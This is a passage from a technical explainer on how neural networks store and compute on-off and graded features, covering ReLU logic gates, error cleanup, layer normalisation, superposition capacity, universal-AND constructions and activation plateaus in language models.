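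$$(1 - e_1) + (1 - e_2) - 1 = 1 - (e_1 + e_2)$$

With $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ as AND, combining two values of 0.9 gives 0.8, a third gives 0.7, and the tenth gives 0, the same result as if all ten were false. A single neuron that takes all ten inputs also outputs 0, because they add up to 9 and $\text{ReLU}(9 - 9) = 0$. The corresponding OR, $\min(1, a + b)$, can turn nearly false inputs into a fully true output, since ten inputs of 0.1 add up to 1.

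Such a zero also hinders training, which relies on the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) explains that the Łukasiewicz AND of $n$ inputs has a nonzero gradient when the inputs add up to more than $n - 1$. Below that threshold, small changes to the inputs have no effect on the output. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) points out that, for two inputs, half of all possible pairs have a sum below the threshold.

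XOR can go wrong after a single step. Two inputs of 0.6 both lean towards true, so their XOR should lean towards false. The two ReLU neurons instead give

$$\text{ReLU}(1.2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(0.2) = 1.2 - 0.4 = 0.8$$

These neurons depend only on the sum of their inputs, so they give the same output for two inputs of 0.6 as for 1 and 0.2, where 0.8 is a sensible answer. Another formula, $\text{ReLU}(a - b) + \text{ReLU}(b - a)$, is also correct on bits and gives 0 for two inputs of 0.6. But it gives only 0.2 for 0.4 and 0.6, where the answer should lean towards true.

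The product formula $a + b - 2ab$ gives 0.48 for 0.6 and 0.6, and 0.52 for 0.4 and 0.6. Both results are on the correct side of one half, but only barely. They are on the correct side because, in the sign code, the sign of a product depends only on the signs of its factors. But inputs of magnitude 0.2 produce an output of magnitude 0.04, so each further XOR brings the result closer to zero.

The same difference between bits and graded values arises in differentiable logic gate networks, whose neurons are logic gates. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes how training replaces each gate with a smooth formula, such as $ab$ for AND, and lets every neuron mix several gates. After training, each neuron keeps only its most likely gate. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) recounts an analysis by Kim that separates the effect of dropping the mixtures from that of evaluating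 the chosen gates as Boolean functions. With binary inputs, only the first effect remains, because the smooth formulas match the truth tables.

### Restoring clean values

To carry out many logical steps in a row, a network needs a way to restore values to 0 or 1 before errors accumulate. Yang and colleagues do this with two ReLU neurons:

$$R(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}\big(x - \tfrac{1}{4}\big) - 2\,\text{ReLU}\big(x - \tfrac{3}{4}\big)$$

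The output of $R$ is 0 for inputs up to ¼, 1 for inputs from ¾ onwards, and rises steadily in between. Applying $R$ after every AND fixes the chain of ten. The first two inputs give 0.8, which $R$ raises to 1. Combining this with the next 0.9 gives 0.9, which $R$ again raises to 1, and so on to the end. A single ten-input neuron, however, outputs 0 before $R$ can act, so in that case $R$ has to be applied to the inputs first.

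If both inputs of $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ are within ⅛ of a clean value, the output is within ¼ of the right answer, and applying $R$ makes it exact. Errors within this limit therefore never carry over to the next step, however long the chain. Without $R$, each layer can enlarge the error it receives. In the bounds that Yang and colleagues give for ReLU layers, each layer multiplies the error by a constant, so the bound can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

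A ReLU network can't make $R$ a perfect step, because its output must change continuously. Between ¼ and ¾, $R$ doubles a value's distance from ½. Applying $R$ repeatedly takes 0.6 to 0.7, then 0.9, then 1, but leaves 0.5 unchanged. A steeper version would leave fewer values in the middle, but it would magnify any interference there. $R$ also discards information, since it maps both 0.8 and 0.95 to 1. A model that also needs the original value must write the clean value along a different direction.

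In attention, the softmax never gives one token all of the weight, so a head that looks up a stored bit gets a mixture of that bit and others. Yang and colleagues make the scores large enough to bring the mixture within ¼ of the right bit, then apply $R$. For texts of up to 1,000 tokens, a score about 9 (the natural logarithm of 8,000) higher than every other token's is enough.

### Truth values under layer normalisation

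Clean values in the residual stream may still change before a layer reads them. In the standard design, each attention and MLP step reads the activation vector through layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean $\mu$ of all the entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{LN}(x)_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A learned scale and shift for each entry usually follow. Normalization makes the input a layer receives for one truth value depend on all the others. In the table below, four entries hold four zero-one features, and a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ on the first two. The table leaves out $\varepsilon$ and the learned scale and shift.

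| Stored values | After normalisation | AND should be | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73) | 1 | 0.15 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 0 | 0.15 |

The neuron outputs 0.15 whether AND is true or false, so no later step can recover the answer from its output alone. Storing all four features in the sign code would make no difference, because the conversion $s = 2b - 1$ stretches and shifts every entry equally, and normalisation undoes both changes.

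Storing each truth value in two entries instead of one preserves it through normalisation. Yang and colleagues describe a code that stores true as $(1, -1)$ and false as $(-1, 1)$. If all entries come in such pairs, their mean is always 0 and their standard deviation always 1, so normalisation leaves them unchanged. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) uses $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ instead, which makes the mean and standard deviation both always ½, and the learned scale and shift can restore the original values.

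A graded value $x$ can also be stored as $(x, -x)$, but normalisation preserves only its sign. The mean is still 0, but the standard deviation depends on the other values. For example, normalisation leaves $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ unchanged, but $(1, -1, 7, -7)$ has a standard deviation of 5, so the stored 1 becomes 0.2. This is a problem for a neuron such as $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, because its inputs shrink while its bias does not. The model can avoid this by storing the constant 1 as another pair, $(1, -1)$, and using that in place of the bias. If normalisation multiplies everything by $c$, the neuron outputs $c$ times the correct value.

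Layer normalisation can restore clean values. Yang and colleagues describe a construction that first clips every entry to $+\delta$ or $-\delta$, where $\delta$ is small. If the entries come in pairs of opposite sign and $\varepsilon$ is zero, normalisation then scales them all to +1 or −1, however small $\delta$ is. Every entry must be at least $\delta$ in size before clipping, which rules out signed features that can also be zero. A nonzero $\varepsilon$ weakens the scaling when $\delta$ is small. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001, entries of 0.01 grow to about 0.95, but entries of 0.001 grow only to about 0.30.

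## How many features of each kind fit in one activation vector

The hand-built circuits of Yang and colleagues give each truth value its own entry or pair of entries, so a vector with 4,096 entries can hold at most 4,096 truth values. To store more features, a model has to use overlapping directions and accept some interference. An on-off feature can be read correctly under much more interference than a graded one, because its two values are further apart.

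### The noise in one reading

Let $d$ be the number of entries in the activation vector. A simple way to get many nearly perpendicular directions is to choose them at random, setting each entry to $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ with equal chance. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses this construction. Each direction has length one. The inner product of two directions is a sum of $d$ terms, each $+1/d$ or $-1/d$, so its mean is zero and its variance is $d \times 1/d^2 = 1/d$. With 4,096 entries, the standard deviation, which is the typical size of the overlap, is $1/64$, or about 0.016.

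Now suppose that $k$ features are active with value 1. A neuron that reads feature $j$ with an inner product gets

$$x \cdot u_j = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(u_i \cdot u_j)$$

The sum on the right is the interference. Each active feature contributes one overlap with variance $1/d$, and the variances of independent terms add, so the interference from $k$ active features has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. This is about 0.1 for $k = 40$.

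To tell on from off, the neuron can use a threshold of ½. It then makes a mistake only if the interference exceeds ½ in the wrong direction. A safety margin of five standard deviations requires

$$5\sqrt{k/d} \le \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k \le \frac{d}{100}$$

With 4,096 entries, about 40 on-off features can be active at once.

The margin has to be this wide because a model may store a very large number of features. Interference from many small independent terms follows a bell curve, so it exceeds five standard deviations in a given direction about three times in ten million. If the model stores a million features, this gives about 0.3 false readings per vector. With a billion features, the margin must be about 6.2 standard deviations to keep the same number of false readings per vector, which lowers the limit from 40 active features to 26. Accurate reading depends much more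 on how many features are active at once than on how many are stored.

### Adding levels and adding a sign

Suppose a graded feature has $L$ equally spaced nonzero levels, the highest of which is 1. Neighbouring levels are $1/L$ apart, so the interference has to stay below $1/(2L)$. The same safety margin gives

$$k \le \frac{d}{100\,L^2}$$

Making all the values larger doesn't help, because the interference grows in proportion.

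| Possible values | Gap between levels | Active features in 4,096 dimensions | Extra bits per active feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 | 40 | 0 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| 0, ½, 1 | ½ | 10 | 1 |
| −1, −½, 0, ½, 1 | ½ | 10 | 2 |
| 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1 | ¼ | 2 | 2 |

These limits are for the worst case, in which all active features have size 1. If the four nonzero levels in the last row are equally common, the average squared value is 0.47 and the limit rises from 2 to 5.

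Adding a sign to features reduces capacity much less than adding levels does. The values −1, 0 and +1 have the same spacing as off and on, and the variance of the interference depends only on squared values, so a −1 disturbs other readings no more than a +1 does. Each active feature therefore carries one more bit with only a small loss of capacity. Interference can push the reading of an inactive signed feature over a threshold on either side, so keeping the number of false readings the same lowers the limit from about 41 to 39.

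If a model stores a million features, choosing which 40 of them are on conveys about 638 bits, and their signs add another 40. If each active feature instead has one of four positive levels, only two features can be active, and their identities and levels together convey about 43 bits.

The number of features that fit depends on how rare each one is. If each is active at one token in a thousand, a model can store about 40,000 on-off features, with 40 active on average. The practical limit is slightly lower because some tokens have more than 40 active. For features with four positive levels, the same calculation gives between 2,000 and 5,000. The model could store 4,096 of these at right angles with no interference, so superposition adds little or no capacity for them unless they are rarer.

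### Unlucky combinations and learned directions

The estimate assumes a random set of active features, but some sets cause much more interference. Among a million random directions, about 30 overlap with a given feature's direction by more than 4/64, four times the typical amount. If eight of those 30 features are active together while the given feature is absent, their interference exceeds ½ and the given feature appears to be on.

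Garg and colleagues study how many dimensions it takes to read every feature correctly for every possible set of $k$ active features. In the worst set, all the overlaps push in the same direction, so the interference grows with $k$ instead of $\sqrt{k}$. They prove that a number of dimensions proportional to

$$\frac{k^2 \log m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough, where $m$ is the number of stored features and $\varepsilon$ the largest permitted error. For a million features, 4,096 dimensions and an error of ½, their construction guarantees only four active features. With $L$ levels the permitted error is $1/(2L)$, so the factor $L^2$ appears here too.

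The required number of dimensions provably must grow almost as fast as $k^2$ for any choice of directions. The proof covers features that are always either zero or one, and the bound still holds if the readout adds a bias and a ReLU.

Training can still improve on random directions. One way is to read a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it. If two features lie along $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, reading the first along $(1, -0.75)$ gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second. But in $d$ dimensions, a reading direction can in general cancel only $d - 1$ other features.

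Training can also spread the directions more evenly. The possible gain is limited, as Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, explain with a known geometric bound. For $m$ directions in $d$ dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{m - d}{d\,(m - 1)}}$$

which approaches $1/\sqrt{d}$ when $m$ is much larger than $d$. In 4,096 dimensions this is 1/64, the typical overlap of random directions. Training can therefore remove unusually large overlaps, but it cannot push all of them below the random average. It can give the most frequent features smaller overlaps at the expense of rare ones.

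Correlations between features may also let a model fit more features than the random estimate allows. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that tended to occur together got perpendicular directions when there was enough space and adjacent directions when there was less. When there was too little space even for that, the network stored only their sum. Arranging features this way avoids much of the interference in the combinations that actually occur.

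### Better decoders

Interference looks random when a neuron reads only one feature, but the other active features determine it completely. A decoder that works out all the active features together can subtract their contributions. Compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering sparse lists of numbers from few measurements, provides such decoders. One standard method picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists of activation values that would produce the observed vector.

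In the earlier example with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the activation vector was $(2, 0)$ and the inner product gave the absent third feature a value of 1.2. Values of 1.4, −0.8 and 1 would also produce this vector, but their absolute values sum to 3.2. The correct values, 2, 0 and 0, sum to 2, the smallest possible total, so the method recovers all three.

Garg and colleagues recount that, with suitable directions, a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ is enough to recover the feature values exactly. The values may be any real numbers, so signs and extra levels take no additional dimensions. The many extra dimensions that graded values need with an inner-product readout are therefore due to the readout.

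A transformer layer, however, computes weighted sums and applies simple activation functions, so it cannot solve this minimisation in one step. Neither can the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder. A researcher with a stronger decoder could recover values that the model's next layer cannot read accurately.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, base their theory on the assumption that sparse features are recoverable in this stronger sense. They require activation values to be zero or more and exclude sets of directions that can nearly cancel each other. These conditions rule out both obvious ways of storing a signed value: positive and negative values along a single direction, or a pair of opposite directions. In their experiments, about 70 per cent of the features found by an autoencoder with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger autoencoders.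 This is evidence that the features are stable, but it does not test whether the model's own values are one-sided.

### Opposite directions in the 2022 toy models

Elhage and colleagues did allow opposite directions, and their networks used them often. Each network squeezed a list of feature values $a$ into a shorter vector $h$ and tried to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wa, \qquad \hat{a} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

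The columns of $W$ are the feature directions. Without the ReLU, the network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU, a single dimension can hold two features, one along +1 and the other along −1, an arrangement Elhage and colleagues call antipodal. The table shows how this arrangement processes a few inputs when the bias is zero.

| First feature | Second feature | Stored number | Output |
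|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 and 0 |
| 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 and 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0 |
| −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 and 0.7 |

In the first row, the reading for the second feature is −0.7, which the ReLU turns into zero. Negative interference therefore does no harm as long as only one feature is active. The third row shows the harm it does when both are active. If each feature is active independently on 1 per cent of inputs, both are active on one input in 10,000.

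In an experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, networks stored two features per dimension, or about 60 in total, over a wide range of sparsity. This arrangement preserves a feature's exact value when no other feature is active, so it suits graded features as well as binary ones.

Some tighter arrangements distort graded features. Five features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon, in which neighbouring directions overlap by about 0.31. A negative bias can remove this positive interference. If one chooses the bias and the length of the directions so that on-off features, active one at a time, come out as exactly 0 or 1, a graded value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28.

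The last row of the table shows why a feature that needs both signs cannot share a dimension in this way. A value of −0.7 for the first feature produces the same stored number as +0.7 for the second. No decoder can distinguish the two cases using that number alone, and a ReLU output also could not return the negative value. One dimension can hold two one-sided features or one signed feature. Allowing both signs used almost no extra capacity with random directions, but here it takes the place of a second feature. This is because the antipodal arrangement saves space only if negative readings have no meaning.

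A signed feature can be viewed as an antipodal pair of features that never occur together, such as "double quote" and "single quote". For such a pair, the failure in the third row never arises. Elhage and colleagues found that mutually exclusive features tended to interfere negatively in their networks. The opposed latents in language models, discussed later, would fit this pattern. Elhage and colleagues used signed inputs only in a separate test of computing on packed features, where the network needed one neuron for the positive side of each input and another for the negative side. They were especially unsure whether this geometry carries over to real networks.

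### Measuring superposition in trained networks

Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models show strong superposition, in which all features have a direction but the directions overlap. Counting features in a trained network is harder than in a toy model because nobody knows the true list. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the count from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They add up the absolute values of each latent over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives each latent a share $p_i$. The effective number of features is then

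$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $H$ is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. Ten latents with equal shares give $F = 10$, and ten with unequal shares give a smaller $F$. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition.

The measure $F$ depends on magnitude. Suppose two binary features are on equally often, but one has the value 1 when on and the other has the value 9. Their shares are 0.1 and 0.9, so $F$ is about 1.4 instead of 2, even if later layers use only whether each feature is on. Bereska and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that counting on and off states would lose information about how much capacity each feature uses. But the measure ignores signs. Four equally used signed features count as four if each has one signed latent, but as eight if an ordinary autoencoder splits each evenly into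 two opposed latents. $F$ therefore cannot be used to identify which encoding a network uses.

To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models with 20 features and 5 neurons. Estimates from autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with the values computed directly from the models' weights. The features were again one-sided and graded, so the test gives little evidence about how well the measure works for signed ones.

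For an early MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model whose activation vectors have 512 entries, Bereska and colleagues give two figures, 5,600 and 10,000 effective features, or about 11 and 20 per dimension. But when they compressed small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, performance collapsed before the effective features outnumbered the dimensions. They attribute this to a lack of sparsity, since such tasks use mostly the same features on every input.

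Bereska and colleagues describe $F$ as the smallest number of neurons that could represent the features without interference, but giving every feature a perpendicular direction can take more than $F$ dimensions. In their example, $F$ is 50 for 1,000 features because most are rarely active, yet 1,000 perpendicular directions still need 1,000 dimensions. $F$ also depends on the autoencoder. With a weak sparsity penalty, it kept growing as they added latents. They recommend using $F$ to compare networks under identical settings instead of as an absolute count.

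## Boolean computation with more features than neurons

A model also has to compute with the features it stores. The hand-built circuits of Yang and colleagues use at least one neuron per AND, but a model that stores more features than it has dimensions may need more ANDs than it has neurons. Since few features are active at once, most neurons in such a circuit would output zero nearly all the time, so several ANDs could share the same neurons. Almost all the theory of this sharing assumes binary features.

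### The universal-AND problem

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues posed a test problem called universal AND in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024). The input consists of $m$ features, each 0 or 1, of which at most $s$ are 1. A single layer of ReLU neurons must make the AND of every pair available to later layers. Using a separate neuron to compute $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ for each pair of features $a$ and $b$ would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

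An AND counts as available if some fixed readout vector gives its value, 0 or 1, to within a small error $\varepsilon$ on every allowed input. A linear probe needs only that true cases score higher than false ones. The stricter condition matters for further computation. Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can each be linearly separable while no MLP layer, however wide, makes their AND linearly separable, because true and false cases may lie arbitrarily close together.

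In one solution, each neuron reads a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1. It outputs 0 if at most one of its features is active and 1 if exactly two are. The output doesn't show which two are active, so one reads the AND of a particular pair by averaging all the neurons that read both features.

Random subsets work well only in large layers, but seven carefully chosen subsets of seven features are enough to show the idea.

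| Neuron | Features it reads |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| B | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| D | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| E | 1, 3, 4, 6 |
| F | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| G | 1, 2, 4, 7 |

Every pair of features appears together in exactly two neurons, and no three features appear together in more than one. Features 1 and 2 share neurons F and G, so the average of F and G gives the AND of features 1 and 2.

| Active features | F | G | Average | AND of 1 and 2 |
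|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | true |
| 1 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 1 and 5 | 1 | 0 | ½ | false |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 0 | ½ | false |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 1, 4 and 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 | false |

When at most two features are active, a true AND gives 1 and a false one gives at most ½, so seven neurons compute all 21 ANDs. The inputs have to be sparse because with three active features, a false AND can give the same value as a true one, as the last row shows.

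### How many neurons it takes

Larger layers tolerate more active features. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and each reads any given feature with probability 0.05. A pair of features then shares about $10{,}000 \times 0.05^2 = 25$ neurons. If ten features are active and only one of them belongs to the pair, each shared neuron outputs the number of other active features it reads, which averages $9 \times 0.05 = 0.45$. If both members of the pair are among the ten, the average output is $1 + 8 \times 0.05 = 1.4$.

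A lower probability $p$ reduces the interference, but in a layer of $d$ neurons $p$ can't fall much below $1/\sqrt{d}$, or some pairs will share no neuron. Hänni and colleagues set $p = \log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$. For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the required number of neurons then grows only as a power of $\log m$.

This calculation assumes that each feature has its own input entry. If the features are in superposition, every reading already contains interference, with a typical size of $\sqrt{s/d}$. A neuron reads about $pm$ features, and if the errors are independent, their sum has a typical size of

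$$\sqrt{pm \cdot \frac{s}{d}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{ms}{d^{3/2}}} \qquad \text{for } p \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The sum stays small only if $d$ is larger than about $(ms)^{2/3}$. This rough estimate agrees with the paper's headline figure of about $m^{2/3}$ neurons, up to logarithmic factors. The paper's theorem for a single layer gives a lower figure, about $\sqrt{m}$, while its theorem for deep circuits gives $m^{2/3}$. For a million features, $m^{2/3}$ is 10,000, compared with about 500 billion pairs of features. But the logarithmic factors can be large ($\log^2 m$ is about 190 here), so these results describe how the number of neurons grows with $m$, not how many a real model would need.

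Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights and no bias can solve universal AND. Suppose, for example, that every weight is +1 or −1. The AND of two features can then be read as the average output of the neurons whose weights for those features have the same sign, minus the average output of the other neurons. If only these two features are active, the same-sign neurons have totals of 2 or −2 and output 1 on average, while the others have totals of 0 and output 0, so the difference is 1. If only one of the two is active, both groups output ½ on average, so the difference is 0.

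A linear probe can find the AND of two features even in an untrained layer. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is weak evidence that a model uses the concept.

### Why computing costs more than storing

These neuron counts leave out the readout vectors. Universal AND needs one for every pair of features, and a later layer that uses a particular AND needs that AND's readout vector in its weights. Adler and Shavit (2024) account for these vectors in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. In their problem, a network receives features in superposition, computes $m'$ chosen ANDs and outputs the results in superposition, in a specified order.

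Their lower bound comes from counting. A network with $B$ bits of parameters has at most $2^B$ different settings, and each different task needs its own setting. There are $m'!$ ways to order $m'$ ANDs, so $B$ must be at least

$$\log_2(m'!) \approx m'\log_2 m' - 1.44\,m'$$

If the network has a fixed number of square weight matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight, $B$ grows as the square of the number of neurons $n$, so $n$ must be at least a constant times $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$. Equivalently, $n$ neurons can compute at most a constant times $n^2/\log n$ features. The bound holds for any activation function, even if at most two features are active at once and the network is wrong on a limited share of inputs.

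Adler and Shavit also construct an error-free network with a constant number of layers that performs the computation using $O(\sqrt{m'}\log m')$ neurons, which is within a factor of $\sqrt{\log m'}$ of the lower bound.

For example, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights with 8 bits each holds about 134 million bits, enough for at most about 6.3 million ANDs. Yet a vector with 4,096 entries can store a billion features if no more than about 26 are active at once. In general, storing $m'$ sparse features takes only $O(\log m')$ dimensions, so the gap between how many features can be stored and how many can be computed is exponential. Storage needs so few dimensions because random directions work for any list of features and contain no information about how the features relate, whereas weights that compute chosen ANDs must contain that information.

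Random weights can solve universal AND because the task leaves no choice about which pairs to compute, and because the readout vectors, which fix the order of the results, don't count as part of the network. If the order doesn't matter, Adler and Shavit's bound for error-free networks becomes

$$\Omega\left(m' \log \frac{m(m-1)}{2m'}\right)$$

bits, for $m'$ up to half of all pairs. The logarithm shrinks as $m'$ grows, since a larger share of the pairs leaves less to choose.

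Adler and Shavit's construction is practical only for extremely sparse features. Allowing up to $v$ active features instead of two multiplies the number of neurons by a factor on the order of $v\,2^v \log m$. For the 40 on-off features that can be active at once in 4,096 dimensions, $2^v$ alone is more than a trillion. Real networks may need fewer neurons, because the lower bound does not grow in this way and tolerating some errors may reduce the number required.

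### Shared codes in small trained networks

Adler and Shavit's construction assigns a random set of neurons to each AND to be computed and sends both inputs to that set. Every neuron in the set computes the same AND, and averaging over them reduces interference from other ANDs whose sets overlap with it. Hänni and colleagues' construction instead assigns a random set of neurons to each input, and the neurons that belong to both inputs' sets compute their AND. Adler and Shavit use a version of this method for inputs that take part in many ANDs.

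In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) called the first pattern feature channel coding and looked for it in trained networks. One of their networks had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. The inputs were divided into eight pairs, and the network had to output true if both inputs in at least one pair were active. They trained it on 30,000 random examples, each with two to six active inputs.

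The pattern was found by looking only at the signs of the weights and at which hidden neurons had a positive weight to the output. Among those neurons, the two inputs of each pair had nearly identical weights. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, both had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different pairs and shared only neurons 0 and 4, so activating them together gave a much weaker signal. The neurons also had negative biases, as in $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, although the exact values differed.

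The neurons with a negative weight to the output tended to have weights of opposite sign for the two inputs of a pair. They therefore responded when one input was active without the other, and their responses counted against the answer "true".

These patterns were clear enough to reveal the formula that a network had learned. Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of the first layer's weights and paired each input with the other input whose weights correlated most strongly with its own. When a network had enough training data to generalise well, this method recovered nearly all the pairs in the formula.

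In a second set of experiments, each network had 32 inputs and had to detect between 2 and 64 groups of four inputs. The networks had 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons. Errors began when there were about as many groups as hidden neurons. By that point, the average group had fewer than two neurons with a positive output weight and positive weights from all four of its inputs.

This limit follows from counting weights. With 32 neurons and 32 inputs, the first layer has 1,024 weights. About half the neurons have a positive output weight, and about half of those neurons' input weights are positive, which leaves 256. A neuron uses four of these weights to detect a group of four inputs, so the network can fit about 64 such detectors, or two for each of 32 groups. Adler and colleagues found no sign that the networks switched to a different method when they ran out of weights for more detectors.

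The experiments show that training can spread one AND over several neurons and let several ANDs share a neuron, even when there are enough neurons to keep them apart. They don't show that training can produce a network that computes more features than it has neurons. Every input had its own entry, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the networks in the second experiment did not really achieve superposition.

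### A dense solution to universal AND

The toy model in Newgas's *Compressed Computation* (2025) computed more ANDs than it had neurons. It had 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 hidden neurons. A trained linear readout had to produce the AND of all 4,950 pairs of inputs from the neurons' outputs. Since most pairs are inactive on any given input, Newgas weighted the training so that pairs with zero, one and two active members had equal influence.

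Every neuron in the network learned a substantial weight from every input, rather than from a sparse random subset of them. The weights took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and about −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups by the signs of their two weights. The table shows each group's output with a bias of 0.05 and no interference from other inputs.

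| First input | Second input | Both + | + and − | − and + | Both − | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column computes AND by adding the two groups with equal signs, subtracting the two with opposite signs and multiplying the result by 4. Other combinations of the four groups give other functions of the same two inputs, including XOR, but they have larger readout weights, which make them more sensitive to noise.

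Each neuron in the dense circuit receives more interference than in the sparse one, but the readout can average over all the neurons instead of a few. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error is proportional to $s^2/d$ in the dense circuit and, ignoring logarithmic factors, to $s/\sqrt{d}$ in the sparse one. By this estimate, the dense circuit is more accurate when few inputs are active and the layer is wide. The estimate relies on unproved approximations. It also applies only to very large layers, because with 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons the formula $p = \log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$ gives 0.67, which is too high for the sparse circuit to be sparse.

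Training still produced the dense circuit with about 5,000 neurons, enough for every pair of inputs to have its own. Training tended to fail when 10 or more inputs were active, especially if there were no more neurons than inputs. Some networks then output roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs instead of their AND.

It is unclear how much of this solution came from training. When Newgas fixed the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout used the neurons in a similar way. This fits Hänni and colleagues' theorem about random layers, so finding such a circuit in a trained model would not by itself show that the model had learned to compute those ANDs. Two-valued weights improved the accuracy only by a constant factor, and Newgas doesn't expect such clean values outside toy models. They also don't make the neurons' outputs binary, since the first group in the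 table has three different values.

### Error correction in deep circuits

A deep circuit has to remove errors before they build up from layer to layer. Yang and colleagues' method uses two ReLU neurons for each truth value, which is too many when there are more features than neurons.

Hänni and colleagues clean all the features together. A layer reads each feature and writes it as +1 or −1 to about $\sqrt{d/s}$ randomly chosen neurons. With $d = 4{,}096$ neurons and $s = 40$ active features, this is about 10 neurons per feature, so the active features write to at most about 400 neurons, and more than two rarely write to the same neuron. Without errors, the value at each neuron would be a whole number, nearly always between −2 and 2. The layer uses a staircase function made of ReLU steps to round each value to the nearest whole number in this range, which removes any error smaller than ⅓.

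The method works for up to about $d^{3/2}$ features, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Hänni and colleagues alternate these layers with AND layers to turn a Boolean circuit with $m$ gates in each of $L$ layers into a network with $2L$ layers and about $m^{2/3}s^2$ neurons per layer. The network is correct on all but a negligible fraction of sufficiently sparse inputs.

### Plateaus in language models

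If a language model corrects errors in this way, small changes to an activation vector should have little effect on the model's output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested this prediction on GPT-2 small. They changed the activation vector at an early layer and found a range of small changes, which they called an activation plateau, over which the output stayed nearly the same. They presented the work as an interim report and asked readers to look for mistakes or trivial explanations.

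A larger study followed later that year. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the activation vectors $A$ and $B$ of two texts at the last token after the first layer, and replaced $A$ with

$$A + \alpha(B - A)$$

for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Then they measured how far the last layer's activation vector moved from its original value. For 1,000 pairs of unrelated texts, it typically changed little near either end and sharply in the middle. The transition was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while models with random weights changed almost linearly.

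Binary features with error correction would produce this shape. On the path from $A$ to $B$, a feature that is on only in $B$ has the value $\alpha$, and one that is on only in $A$ has $1 - \alpha$. If the next layers treat values below ¼ as 0 and values above ¾ as 1, all these features switch in the middle of the path. But other thresholds could produce the same shape. For instance, an attention head may switch from one token to another when their scores cross. The experiment changes the whole vector at once, so it can't show whether the model corrects errors in each feature separately.

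Replacing "mist" with "dust" at the end of "a cloud of mist", however, produced a nearly linear change in the smallest Qwen2 model. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as movement within one stable region. They plot each change as a share of the total change between the two texts, so a straight line could still represent a small total change. A straight line would also be expected if the relevant features were graded. Janiak and colleagues saw similar plateaus in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

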